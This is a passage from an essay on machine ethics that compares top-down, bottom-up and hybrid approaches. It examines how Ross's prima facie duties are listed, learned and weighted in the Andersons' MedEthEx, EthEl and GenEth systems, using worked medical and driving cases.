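# Learning how to weigh fixed moral duties: bottom-up machine ethics or a top-down theory?

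## Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid machine ethics

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to give machines moral standards for their own behaviour, whereas computer ethics deals with what people do with computers. Machine ethics researchers have written programs that advise health-care workers or remind elderly patients to take their medicine, and each such program needs a source for its moral standards.

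Some programs get their moral principles in two steps. The designers supply a short list of moral duties, such as not harming people and respecting their choices. The program then works through cases that ethicists have already judged and extracts a rule about which duty prevails when duties conflict. We call these programs duty-weighting systems. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built the best-known examples, MedEthEx (2006) and GenEth (2014). Such systems are appealing because they take principles from moral philosophy and judgement from cases. It is less clear how much of their moral content comes from the cases and how much the designers put in beforehand.

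### The three approaches

The usual vocabulary comes from *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005), which divided the possible strategies into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) still called this the most influential scheme in the field and used it to sort 48 systems.

In top-down machine ethics, designers build a moral theory or a set of rules into a machine, which then applies it to cases. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, gives the golden rule, utilitarianism and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots as examples of what a designer might build in. The Andersons' first program, Jeremy, is about as pure a specimen as one could ask for. It applies hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest net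 pleasure. As Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, describe the procedure, the user enters three numbers for each person whom an act would affect: the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (say, from −2 to 2), its duration (say, in days) and its probability. The program then computes

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

over all those people, and picks the act with the highest total. An act that would give one person a pleasure of intensity 2 for three days, with probability one half, scores 3. The formula stays the same however many dilemmas Jeremy works through.

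In bottom-up machine ethics, a machine forms its moral standards from examples, feedback or experience. The techniques include neural networks, reinforcement learning (learning from rewards and penalties) and simulated evolution. Wallach says that a top-down theory defines what is moral at the outset, whereas in bottom-up work any goal is an ideal still to be discovered. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor, trained a small neural network on short descriptions such as "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved", each labelled acceptable or unacceptable, without giving it a principle about killing. The network then gave plausible verdicts on many new cases, though Wallach calls the results mixed.

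A hybrid has some moral content that the designers built in and some that the machine learned. Allen, Smit and Wallach thought that hybrids would be necessary wherever neither approach alone met all the requirements. Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) keeps the three-way division, and one of its chapters, *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009), presents Aristotle's virtues as a natural hybrid. Hybrids have remained a minority. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that most designers worked top-down and that a little under a quarter of the systems combined the two approaches. (They also use "hybrid" for machines that mix ethical theories, utilitarian and duty-based ones for instance. That is a separate matter, and the word has only the first meaning in what follows.)

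Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, arrange existing work on a continuum from wholly imposed to wholly inferred morality, rather than in three categories, and argue that researchers have done too little work in the middle. The January 2025 revision is titled *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*. A continuum allows finer distinctions than three categories, but it still assigns one position to a whole system, and a duty-weighting system may have parts at both ends.

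### The standard objections

Critics raise familiar objections to both purely top-down and purely bottom-up approaches, and much of the interest in hybrids comes from the hope that they avoid some of these objections.

The first complaint against top-down systems concerns the choice of theory. Wallach asks whose morality engineers should implement, and doubts that any single theory could make a system's behaviour acceptable to everyone, given that philosophers have failed to settle on one in three thousand years. A machine that only adds up pleasure, such as Jeremy, may sacrifice one person for a larger total, and it ignores what people deserve for their past conduct. The Andersons thought utilitarianism was a good starting point but moved on from it for these reasons. A Kantian machine would protect rights and justice, but it could be criticised for ignoring consequences.

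Rules also conflict. Asimov ranked his three laws in strict order (do not harm humans, obey them, protect yourself) and still drew many plots from the dilemmas they created for robots. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) complain in *Why Machine Ethics?* that the principles philosophers propose often lead to incompatible recommendations, or to none. A designer can rank or weight the rules, but Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that someone must then find the right order and think of every relevant rule in advance.

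General moral terms are also hard to apply to particular situations. A rule against harm is of little use to a machine that cannot recognize harm. People rarely state their moral knowledge in the detail that a program needs, so designers must interpret it first, and Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that they may lose or distort some of it. For consequentialist theories, the difficulty is partly computational, because an act's effects continue indefinitely and someone has to decide where to stop counting them.

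Another problem is rigidity. If a machine follows its rules strictly, someone must add every exception to the rule, which keeps getting longer. If nobody adds them, the machine behaves well only in situations its designers foresaw, a condition that Allen, Wallach and Smit call "bounded morality".

Bottom-up systems seem to avoid the choice of an ethical theory, but they still need a reason to treat their data as morally authoritative. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki, who worked on safety for household robots, proposed using statistical methods to collect opinions and usual behaviour from the web, arguing that machines would be safer "imitating millions, not a few". But millions of people can be wrong. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that until about 150 years ago, large parts of the world broadly agreed that slavery was acceptable. Relying on experts instead does not solve the problem, because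 experts in ethics disagree deeply and some philosophers question whether their expertise makes their judgements any better. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) point out that "values" can mean either what people happen to prefer or ethical principles that one can reasonably defend. Observed behaviour is evidence of people's preferences, but getting from those preferences to defensible principles takes further argument.

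Bottom-up systems are also criticised for being opaque. Guarini's network gives a verdict without a reason, and Wallach thinks that one would have to add top-down principles before it could offer any rationale. The Andersons argue that a machine that makes correct moral judgements, but has no principle by which to justify them, lacks something essential to being an ethical agent. By contrast, *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) credits rule-based systems with making both the built-in knowledge and the resulting behaviour easier to read.

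Good performance on the training cases does not guarantee good performance on new ones. A learner may have picked up a wrong rule that happens to fit the examples, or it may have learned the right rule but have no sound way to extend it to situations unlike the examples. Allen, Wallach and Smit compare this with the moral upbringing of children, which is the most widely practised bottom-up method and is not very reliable even for human beings.

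### Prima facie duties

The Andersons chose a theory that already mixes the others. It comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who published *The Right and the Good* in 1930. Ross's central notion is the prima facie duty, a consideration that always counts for or against an act but that other considerations can outweigh. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way you could help the victims of an accident. You should stop and help, but the promise still gives you a reason to apologise and perhaps to make it up to your friend, which would be odd if the duty had vanished. Ross calls what you ought to do, all things considered, your duty proper, or actual duty.

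The term "prima facie duty" is slightly unfortunate because it suggests a duty that may turn out to be an illusion, whereas Ross means a real duty that other duties can outweigh.

He lists seven such duties, which he thought a mature mind could recognise as self-evident:

- fidelity: keeping promises, including the implicit promise to tell the truth;
- reparation: making good the wrongs one has done;
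- gratitude: returning services that others have done one;
- justice: seeing that people get happiness in proportion to their merit;
- beneficence: improving the condition of others;
- self-improvement: improving one's own virtue or intelligence;
- non-maleficence: not injuring others.

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress drew up a shorter list of four principles for medicine in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Respect for autonomy requires health-care workers not to interfere with a patient's effective exercise of choice. Non-maleficence forbids them to harm the patient, beneficence requires them to promote the patient's welfare, and justice concerns the fair distribution of care and its burdens. Anderson and Anderson count three of the four as derived from Ross, whose list has no separate entry for respect for autonomy. Respect for autonomy is also the most elaborate of the four.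 On the account the Andersons use, a patient's decision is fully autonomous only if it is intentional, rests on sufficient understanding, and is sufficiently free of both outside pressure and internal constraints such as pain, irrational fear or the effects of medication.

Allen, Wallach and Smit translate absolute duties into hard constraints, which a program must never violate, and prima facie duties into soft constraints, which it may stretch in pursuit of other goals. An engineer who sees ethics this way will think the job is to find the right constraints and the right formulas for resolving conflicts between them.

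Soft constraints make a theory of duties less rigid. A duty to keep promises needs no long list of exceptions if stronger duties can override it. But conflicts between duties, which were occasional under Asimov's laws, become normal, and Ross offered no formula for settling them. Anderson and Anderson call the lack of a decision procedure the one major drawback of Ross's theory, and they turned to machine learning to supply one.

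### The Andersons' programs and their labels

The Andersons and Chris Armen presented Jeremy and W.D. in 2004. In W.D., named after W.D. Ross, the user enters how far each possible act satisfies or violates each duty, and the program selects the act with the highest weighted sum. MedEthEx (2006) covers one dilemma, in which a health-care worker must either accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It learns a rule by inductive logic programming, which finds logical rules that cover all positive examples and no negative ones. EthEl (2008) uses MedEthEx's rule to decide when to remind a patient about medication and when to report a refusal to an overseer. GenEth (2014) generalises the method so that ethicists can apply it to other kinds of dilemma.

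Researchers don't all agree on how to classify such programs. Tolmeijer and colleagues sort them as follows, where "optimisation" means that a program scores the options by a preset formula and picks the best.

| Program | Approach | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy | top-down | optimisation |
| W.D. | hybrid | optimisation |
| MedEthEx | hybrid | inductive logic, with knowledge representation |
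| EthEl | top-down | optimisation |
| GenEth | hybrid | inductive logic |

The odd entries are W.D. and EthEl. The survey classifies W.D. as a hybrid although it lists no learning technique for it, and EthEl as top-down although it acts on the same rule that led the survey to call MedEthEx a hybrid. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because two computer scientists did this part of the classification and the team sent a preprint to 45 system authors, 18 of whom replied. The labels are unstable in other places too. The survey puts Guarini's neural network among the hybrids but puts Truth-Teller, a program by Kevin Ashley and Bruce McLaren that compares pairs of real dilemmas about whether to tell the truth, among the top-down systems, because its cases are stored knowledge that the program consults.

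The Andersons describe their own work as a mixture of top-down and bottom-up approaches. In their 2007 article, they say that machine-learning projects in ethics rely to varying degrees on casuistry, the practice of settling new cases by comparing them with old ones on which people agree. They say casuistry alone is not sufficient, so they begin with duties and then abstract a principle from cases. A later paper on an eldercare robot refers to both cases and principles in its title, with the phrase "case-supported principle-based behavior paradigm".

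Wallach and Allen have not kept to one label either. In 2006, writing with Smit, they called the Andersons' system "a learning model based on prima facie duties". A year later, Wallach discussed the medical duties under top-down strategies, as an example of one ethical theory that can predominate within a specific domain. (His list of the four duties omits justice and counts respect and autonomy separately.) Elsewhere in the article, he says the Andersons' adviser shows early promise but may not cope with the nuances of complex cases.

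Hooker and Kim reach yet another verdict in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018). They place the Andersons on the principle-based side of a debate with case-based approaches, and credit them with showing that this side is better. But they also object that the Andersons' system relies on ethicists' moral intuitions about particular cases. Both descriptions are fair, which suggests that they describe different things.

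### Three meanings of "bottom-up"

The labels disagree largely because "bottom-up" can mean three things, which are easy to run together.

Calling an approach to machine ethics "bottom-up" can be a claim about the origin, revision or authority of its moral content. The claim about origin is that a person or program found the content by examining cases. The claim about revision is that further cases can change the content. The claim about authority is that the reason to accept the content is its agreement with sound judgements about cases, so it would lose its support if those judgements were mistaken.

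These do not always go together in practice. EthEl's rule came from cases, but as the Andersons describe it, EthEl applies the rule and does not relearn it. Conversely, a hospital programmer might write by hand the rule "never disclose a patient's records" and add an exception after an incident in which silence nearly led to a death. A case would then have revised a rule that did not come from cases. Cases may also lead someone to a principle whose authority rests on other grounds, much as a mathematician notices a pattern in examples and then proves it. Hooker and Kim want principles with grounds of that sort. They test whether the reasons for an act would still support it if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Lying for convenience fails because nobody would believe the lies if everybody did it. This argument does not rely on any expert's verdict on a case of lying.

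Most of the puzzling labels now make sense. MedEthEx is a hybrid by origin, since its duties came from a book and its rule came from cases. EthEl looks top-down if one considers only how the running program applies a rule it already has. "Principle-based" means that the machine consults an explicit rule when it decides, wherever that rule came from. The complaint about intuitions concerns authority. W.D. is harder to place, and its label would depend on where its weights come from.

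A label for the whole system therefore tells us very little. It is more useful to ask of each part of a duty-weighting system whether different cases, or the same cases with different verdicts, could have changed it. This could happen in two ways. The learning program itself might have produced something else, or it might have carried on as before, leaving the designers to notice the problem and rebuild the part by hand. Only the first is machine learning in any strict sense, though cases still matter in the second.

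The test gives mostly the expected results for the pure types. No dilemma that a user enters will change Jeremy's formula. Different training cases would have changed the connection strengths and verdicts of Guarini's network. But they would not have changed his decision to describe each case by who does what to whom, with what motive and what result, or to allow only two verdicts. Even a plainly bottom-up learner therefore has parts that its designer fixed before training. If different verdicts would have produced a different rule, then the rule depends on the verdicts, but the test doesn't show whether anyone should trust them.

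## The list of duties and whether cases can change it

A duty-weighting system can weigh only the duties on its list, so learning better weights will not make up for a missing duty. Ross arrived at his list by thinking about particular acts. MedEthEx uses a list from a textbook, and GenEth starts with an empty list that an ethicist fills in while entering cases.

### How Ross thought we come to know duties

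In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the chapter of *The Right and the Good* that contains his list of duties, Ross (1930) compares learning a duty to learning arithmetic. We find that two matches and two more make four, then that the same is true of balls on a wire, and by reflecting on such discoveries we come to see that two and two always make four. Similarly, we first see that keeping one particular promise would be prima facie right, then that keeping another would be. Once we are mature enough to think in general terms, we grasp that keeping a promise is prima facie right by its nature.

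The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls this process intuitive induction. In ordinary induction, someone who has tasted ten sour apples from a tree expects the eleventh to be sour, and would be a little surer after a hundred. For Ross, examples help us to see a general duty, but once we have seen it, it is "evident without any need of proof, or of evidence beyond itself". We therefore learn his duties from the bottom up, but their justification does not depend on the cases we learned them from.

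Ross's list of duties is open to revision, up to a point. He offers it "without claiming completeness or finality" because he is certain of the duties on it, which he considers self-evident, but not that he has found them all. He later allowed that new circumstances might lead us to recognise a new duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he expected disputes to concern additions more than removals. Yet he shortened the list himself, arguing that justice and self-improvement both fall under the duty to produce as much good as possible, which leaves five duties. He wavered over justice, sometimes treating it as a duty and sometimes as one of the goods we should promote.

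Other philosophers disagree with Ross about which duties belong on the list. David Phillips, who is broadly sympathetic to Ross, would drop non-maleficence as a separate duty. Richard Price, in the eighteenth century, counted truthfulness as a separate duty, whereas Ross derives it from the duties to keep promises and not harm others. So calling these duties self-evident has not led philosophers to agree on what they are, and anyone who programs such a list into a machine takes a side in that disagreement.

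Ross also regards the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" as the data of ethics, much as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science. The philosopher has to compare these convictions and remove any contradictions, giving up a conviction only when it conflicts with another that stands up better to reflection.

Ross thinks we can be certain that a particular act is right in so far as it keeps a promise, but whether it is right all things considered is only a matter of "probable opinion". The two judgements can also conflict, as when it is right to miss the appointment and help the accident victims, although the promise still counts in favour of going. This matters a good deal for machine learning, because somebody who knew only the overall verdict could not work out from it that promises count for anything, and would need to have seen the relevance of the promise separately.

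### MedEthEx's borrowed list

Anderson, Anderson and Armen had to choose a list of duties before they could train a system. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006) gives five reasons for starting with Beauchamp and Childress's principles and with medical dilemmas. First, four duties are more manageable than Ross's seven. Second, a member of the team had a background in biomedical ethics. Third, health-care workers usually have the information they need to judge whether a duty is at stake, and how seriously. Fourth, biomedical ethicists agree with one another more than ethicists in other applied fields do. Fifth, advice is urgently needed because research keeps creating new dilemmas and the baby boomers are ageing.

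These are sensible reasons to start a research project there, but they give little reason to think that the four principles are the right ones. Only the point about agreement has much to do with ethics, and even that is just a reason to expect usable verdicts.

MedEthEx covers one dilemma, a patient's refusal of treatment, for which the team kept three of the four duties: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. They left justice for later, saying it would be interesting to see how far bioethicists agree about cases involving it.

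Suppose that justice did matter to a refusal. Two patients refuse the same treatment for the same reasons and with the same prospects, but the second occupies the hospital's last intensive-care bed and somebody else needs it. An ethicist might think that the doctor should try again to persuade the first patient but accept the second one's decision. MedEthEx records each action as three levels, whole numbers for how far it satisfies or violates each duty. Both patients' cases would have the same levels, so no rule about the three duties could produce both verdicts. The program cannot add a fourth duty to tell the patients apart, so the designers would have to rebuild it.

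So no training case can add a duty to MedEthEx's list or remove one. With different verdicts, the program might have learned a rule in which a duty such as beneficence never made any difference, but beneficence would still be on the list, and the ethicist would still have to score every case for it.

By 2007 the Andersons had recognized this limitation and were saying that they might need to add duties to distinguish cases that would otherwise look the same. They designed GenEth to make such additions part of the ordinary procedure.

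### GenEth's dialogue with an ethicist

According to its subtitle, *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) aims to have a machine learn features of dilemmas and prima facie duties, as well as decision principles, "through a Dialogue with Ethicists". On their project website, Anderson and Anderson also speak of determining features and duties from cases on which there is a consensus.

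Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, explain how the dialogue works. The program has no prior knowledge of which features or duties matter in a given field, and its initial rule treats all actions as equally preferable. From there it proceeds as follows:

1. The ethicist enters a type of dilemma with two possible actions.
2. The ethicist describes a particular case and says which action is preferable, relying on a consensus among ethicists.
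3. The ethicist names the ethically relevant features of the case, such as harm or respect for autonomy, and says to what degree each action has or lacks them.
4. The program attaches a duty to each feature, either to maximise it or to minimise it.
5. The program updates its representation of the cases to include any new duties and wider ranges of levels, and then learns a rule that fits every case so far.

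If two cases have the same features to the same degree but opposite verdicts, the program detects a contradiction. The ethicist then has to find a difference between the cases, either by adding a feature or by allowing a wider range of levels for an existing one.

The Andersons' example is a car that can take over from its driver when the driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. They use six cases and go through the first four in detail.

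| Case | Situation | Preferred action | What the ethicist adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | Three features: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respect for the driver's autonomy |
| 2 | The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | Nothing |
| 3 | The driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in control | Two features: keeping within the speed limit, preventing imminent harm to persons |
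| 4 | A bale of hay lies ahead, another vehicle is close behind, and the driver starts to brake | Take control | Wider ranges for preventing collisions and preventing harm |
| 5 | The driver is far over the speed limit with no apparent excuse | Take control | A wider range for keeping within the speed limit |
| 6 | A person is in the road and the driver has not begun to brake | Take control | Nothing |

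In case 3 the two new features start with levels from −1 to 1. In case 4 the ethicist wants to record that the danger to the driver is serious, so the ranges for preventing harm and preventing collisions both grow to run from −2 to 2. MedEthEx could not have made either change without its programmers. GenEth's list grows as cases come in, and it can also shrink, since the Andersons say that the features and their ranges expand and contract to suit the current set of cases.

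But the ethicist has to think of the features, because GenEth does not read the story about the hospital and detect that a life may be at stake. No contradiction forced the ethicist to make the changes in case 3 or case 4. If the ethicist had scored case 3 on only the first three features, it would have matched case 1 in everything that affects the choice, and the two cases have the same verdict. With the narrower ranges, case 4 would not have contradicted any of the three earlier cases. The ethicist added the features because they seemed relevant, which is roughly how Ross thinks we discover duties. A user can even add, rename or delete features in GenEth's interface without entering a case.

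### Can the program tell which way a duty points?

The inference from features to duties looks more like learning, because the program is supposed to work out for itself whether a feature is good or bad. According to Anderson and Anderson, GenEth infers a duty to maximise a feature if the preferred action has it or the rejected action lacks it, and a duty to minimise a feature if the preferred action lacks it or the rejected action has it.

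This rule does not produce the duties listed in the Andersons' own example. In case 3 the preferred action is to let the driver go on speeding. Keeping within the speed limit is therefore absent from the preferred action and present in the rejected one, so the rule implies a duty to *minimise* it. The Andersons obviously want a duty to maximise it, and that is what they list. In case 1, both actions prevent a collision equally well and both involve leaving the lane, so the verdict is no evidence about whether either feature is good. The list nevertheless gains duties to maximise both. Before describing the run, the Andersons comment that duties to maximise all five features "seem most appropriate", so a person probably decided which features to maximise.

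The rule is flawed because the right action often violates some duty. If we applied the same inference to Ross's accident, where the right action breaks a promise, we would conclude that we have a duty to keep as few promises as possible.

A more careful inference could still recover much of this from the cases. In case 1 the two actions differ only in their respect for the driver's autonomy, so if autonomy matters at all, respecting it must count in favour of an action. In case 2 taking control is right even though it overrides the driver, and its only advantage is staying in lane, so staying in lane must be good. The same reasoning works for the speed limit in case 5 and for preventing harm in case 6. The cases leave open whether preventing collisions is good, because the two actions differ in that respect only in case 4, where taking control also prevents serious harm, which is enough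 to explain the verdict. The six verdicts can thus fix the direction of four duties, provided somebody has already named the features and each feature always counts the same way.

### Many repairs for one contradiction

GenEth's ability to detect contradictions between cases is useful because someone who has entered several dozen could easily miss one. Anderson and Anderson argue that if the verdicts in two contradictory cases are both correct, the cases must differ in quality or degree. That is true, but it doesn't show what the difference is.

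Suppose the ethicist had scored case 3, the drive to hospital, on only the first three features. The program then receives case 5, in which a driver is speeding for no apparent reason. The two cases are alike on those three features, because in both, taking control overrides the driver, leaving the driver alone does not, and nothing else is at stake. The verdicts are opposite, so the program would detect a contradiction. There are two ways to remove it.

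- The ethicist could add the speed limit as a feature with a wide range of levels. The driver in case 3 is somewhat over the limit and the driver in case 5 is far over it.
- The ethicist could add the speed limit with only a narrow range, so that all speeding scores the same, and add the prevention of harm as well. Leaving the driver alone helps to prevent harm in case 3 but not in case 5.

Both repairs fit the two verdicts, as well as cases 1 and 2, but they give different answers for other drivers. If someone is slightly over the limit for no good reason, the first repair gives this driver the same levels as the one in case 3, so the car should leave the driver alone. With the second, the levels match case 5, so the car should take control. If a driver is racing to hospital far above the limit, the car should take control under the first repair and do nothing under the second.

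The ethicist may well have good reasons for preferring one of these repairs, or for recording both differences, as the Andersons' own levels do. But those reasons come from the ethicist's understanding of the situations, not from the contradiction. With enough imagination, one can find a feature that separates almost any pair of cases, so it is hard for a case that doesn't fit to count against the approach.

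Another option is to change a verdict. The argument that there must be a hidden difference depends on both verdicts being correct, and one of them may have been a mistake. GenEth lets its user edit and delete cases, so the user can follow Ross's advice to give up whichever conviction stands up less well to reflection, but GenEth cannot determine which conviction that is.

The method can also miss something important that an ethicist has overlooked, because a contradiction, as the Andersons define it, requires two cases with identical features and levels. If no two cases match in this way, nothing draws attention to the omission.

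### What the dialogue cannot change

Critics of a fixed structure might still complain that GenEth only lets the ethicist change what goes into it. The Andersons anticipate a version of this complaint when they discuss J. R. Quinlan, a computer scientist who worked on learning from examples. Quinlan saw two weaknesses in representing things as lists of attributes with values. One has to describe everything with the same fixed set of attributes, and the rules can refer only to those attributes.

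GenEth's expandable list deals with the first weakness. Anderson and Anderson reply to the second that ethical principles do seem to be fully expressible in this form. They may be right, but cases entered into GenEth cannot test the claim, because the program can only use cases that are already in that form. Each action must be described as a set of features that come in degrees, and each feature carries a duty to maximize or minimize it. An ethicist who thinks a doctor can be either too frank or not frank enough with a frightened patient cannot enter frankness as a single feature. The ethicist has to divide it into other features, such as distress and understanding, and something may be lost in the process.

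The Andersons also exclude time and probability from the list. They call these "meta-features", which affect the levels of other features but are not ethically relevant features themselves. This is reasonable, and they leave room for attaching probabilities to parts of the learned rule in future. But it is a position in moral theory that did not come from the driving cases.

GenEth does much better than MedEthEx at letting cases change the list of duties. New cases can lead to new duties without any reprogramming, and the program can detect when the present list is inadequate, but it can't add duties by itself. The ethicist who uses the program decides which duties there are and has to supply each addition, using the designers' fixed definition of a duty.

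### Why choose Ross's theory?

Some critics would object to the choice of theory rather than to how the list of duties grows. The question of whose morality engineers should implement also applies to duty-weighting systems, because someone decided that a machine should have several duties that can override one another.

The Andersons did argue for this choice. Anderson and colleagues want a theory that is consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They think hedonistic act utilitarianism can pass the first three tests but fails the last when it would sacrifice one person for a greater total of pleasure. They reject both it and Kant's theory because they think any theory with a single absolute duty misses how obligations can conflict. Ross's duties are intuitively plausible, but Anderson and colleagues admit that his theory could fail all four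 tests until it has a decision procedure.

So particular cases did help the designers choose the theory, but they made that choice before there was a program to train, and MedEthEx's learner could not have reversed it.

Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, would have decided differently. They argue that artificial agents have one overriding duty, which is to satisfice expected welfare, because human beings have that overriding duty and artificial agents have the same duties as human beings. To satisfice is to do well enough rather than as well as possible. In their version, a choice is good enough if it makes some people happier overall without making anyone unhappy.

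They don't think that today's machines should simply start calculating happiness. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher R. M. Hare between critical thinking, in which one has time and information enough to work out the consequences, and everyday thinking, in which one relies on rules that usually turn out well. Prima facie duties make good everyday rules, and Lucas and Comstock agree that an artificial carer should begin with something like them. A future machine, which they call HedonMed, would follow such rules only when it lacked the time or information for a full calculation. It would value a patient's autonomy as a part of the patient's welfare. On rare occasions it would therefore override a fully autonomous refusal, which they believe the Andersons' EthEl would never do. (They describe EthEl as adding up the levels for each action and choosing the larger total. EthEl does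 not work like that, but their objection does not depend on it.)

Lucas and Comstock also respond to the Andersons' reasons for preferring a theory with several duties. The Andersons say that such a plural theory reflects the complexity of moral deliberation. Lucas and Comstock agree that it does now, but think our considered judgements may change as we learn more. The Andersons also say that it combines the strengths of theories about consequences and theories about duties, and Lucas and Comstock reply that Hare's two levels do this as well. The Andersons' other claim is that a plural theory adapts to different fields and allows needed exceptions. Lucas and Comstock find the first part unclear and suspect that the second begs the question, because a moral theory should determine whether the exceptions we ordinarily make are justified.

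This last point has some force, because a theory that might correct our intuitions starts at a disadvantage if every theory must agree with them. But the argument for a single duty has a similar problem, since its first premise contains nearly the whole conclusion. Lucas and Comstock openly assume that consequences determine what is right and that happiness is the only good. They also concede that HedonMed, like EthEl, would have to start from experts' intuitions, because there is nowhere else to start. The two sides disagree over whether later calculations may overrule those intuitions.

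Ross uses promises to argue against a single duty. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good, and that breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom you have promised nothing. Ross thinks few of us would feel bound to break the promise for one extra unit. A utilitarian can answer that these figures omit the effects on trust. Keeping promises strengthens trust, which adds some amount *x*, and breaking them weakens it, which subtracts some amount *y*. On this view, the comparison is between 1,000 + *x* and 1,001 − *y*, which favors keeping the promise.

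Ross replies by setting the immediate good of breaking the promise at 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*. Subtracting *y* for the damage to trust leaves 1,000 + *x* + *z*, which is *z* more than the 1,000 + *x* from keeping it. The utilitarian must then recommend breaking the promise, however small *z* is. Ross doubts that anyone thinks about promises this way. He also imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Nobody else's trust is at stake, yet the duty still seems to hold.

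These examples are persuasive but not conclusive. W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, a contemporary critic of Ross, described a man who promises to replace a friend's violin string by the next afternoon. The friend then falls ill and will never play again. Most people would say the promise no longer binds, and a utilitarian can easily explain why, since a new string would do no good. Ross answered that we must interpret promises with some common sense, and that both men assumed the friend would be able to play. The obvious reply is that we interpret the promise that way because keeping it would be pointless. Some defenders of a single duty count promise-keeping itself as one of the goods to produce. That brings their verdicts closer to Ross's, but they may then have to weigh several goods against each other, just as he weighs several duties.

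GenEth would accept a list with welfare as its only feature. Ross, however, thought that if two acts would produce equal amounts of good and one of them would also keep a promise, he should keep the promise. On a list that contains only welfare, the two acts have identical levels, so no rule could rank one above the other. The ethicist would have to add a second feature or withdraw Ross's verdict. Ross would add the feature, while Lucas and Comstock would presumably withdraw the verdict, and the program has no grounds for choosing between these responses.

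Nor is the program quite neutral between the theories. GenEth stores each case as differentials, that is, one action's level on a duty minus the other action's level on the same duty. Suppose that any act with a welfare level of 0 or more is good enough. If two acts have levels 2 and 0, both are acceptable. If they have levels 1 and −1, only one is. The differential is 2 in both cases, so GenEth could learn a rule that favours more welfare but could not learn the satisficing rule that Lucas and Comstock advocate. (They may not mind much. Their conclusion speaks of a duty to produce "the greatest good", which is a maximising rule.)

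There is another reason to start a learning system with several duties, and it holds even if Ross is wrong. If only welfare matters, a program with welfare, autonomy and promise-keeping on its list can still learn a rule in which the last two make no difference. But a program with only welfare on its list cannot learn that promises matter. The drawback of a longer list is that each added duty multiplies the possible combinations of levels, so a handful of expert verdicts covers a smaller share of them.

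## Turning a case into numbers, and whether the system learns weights

Once a system has its list of duties, someone has to describe each case in terms of those duties. MedEthEx is the clearest example, because Anderson and colleagues published the meaning of every level it uses and the numbers for all four of its training cases. Readers can therefore check how much those numbers determine before learning starts, and whether what the program learned can properly be called weights.

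### The treatment-refusal dilemma

MedEthEx covers one dilemma, which is whether a health-care professional should accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Forcing the treatment on the patient is not an option. Trying again may intrude on a choice that belongs to the patient, but the patient may be refusing because of a misunderstanding, pressure from relatives, or an illness that clouds judgement.

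The ethicist who trains the program chooses each level in words, from "very satisfied" to "very violated", and the program stores it as a number from +2 to −2. For this dilemma, the numbers mean the following.

| Level | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | This action will probably prevent severe harm | This action will probably improve the patient's quality of life significantly | The professional accepts the decision and believes it is fully autonomous |
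| +1 | This action will probably prevent some harm | This action will probably improve it somewhat | The professional accepts the decision but believes it is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | This action will probably neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action will probably improve it | Does not occur |
| −1 | This action will probably cause some preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved it somewhat | The professional tries again |
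| −2 | This action will probably cause severe preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved it significantly | Does not occur |

Trying again always has a level of −1 for autonomy, and accepting has either +1 or +2, so there are two possibilities for autonomy. For harm and benefit, the two options have opposite levels. If trying again would prevent severe harm, for example, it gets +2 and accepting gets −2. Harm and benefit can each be none, some or a lot, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible cases. The team trained MedEthEx on four of them. The table lists the levels in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

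| Case | The refusal | Try again | Accept | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A patient with a probably fatal infection refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| 2 | A patient with a virus refuses a medicine that could only ease some symptoms, because of untrue rumours that it is unsafe | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
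| 3 | A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| 4 | A patient whom others have often rejected because of a large growth on his face refuses simple, safe surgery, because he is depressed and resigned to being an outcast | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

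A doctor does not need to know these numbers to use the finished program. Each duty has a short questionnaire, in which every answer leads to another question or to a level. The designers built the questionnaires from what ethicists told them about the dilemma. For EthEl, the medication reminder, a doctor enters the greatest harm that a missed dose could do, the number of hours before that harm would occur, and the same information about the benefit. The program then raises the levels itself as the hours pass.

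### What the numbers already settle

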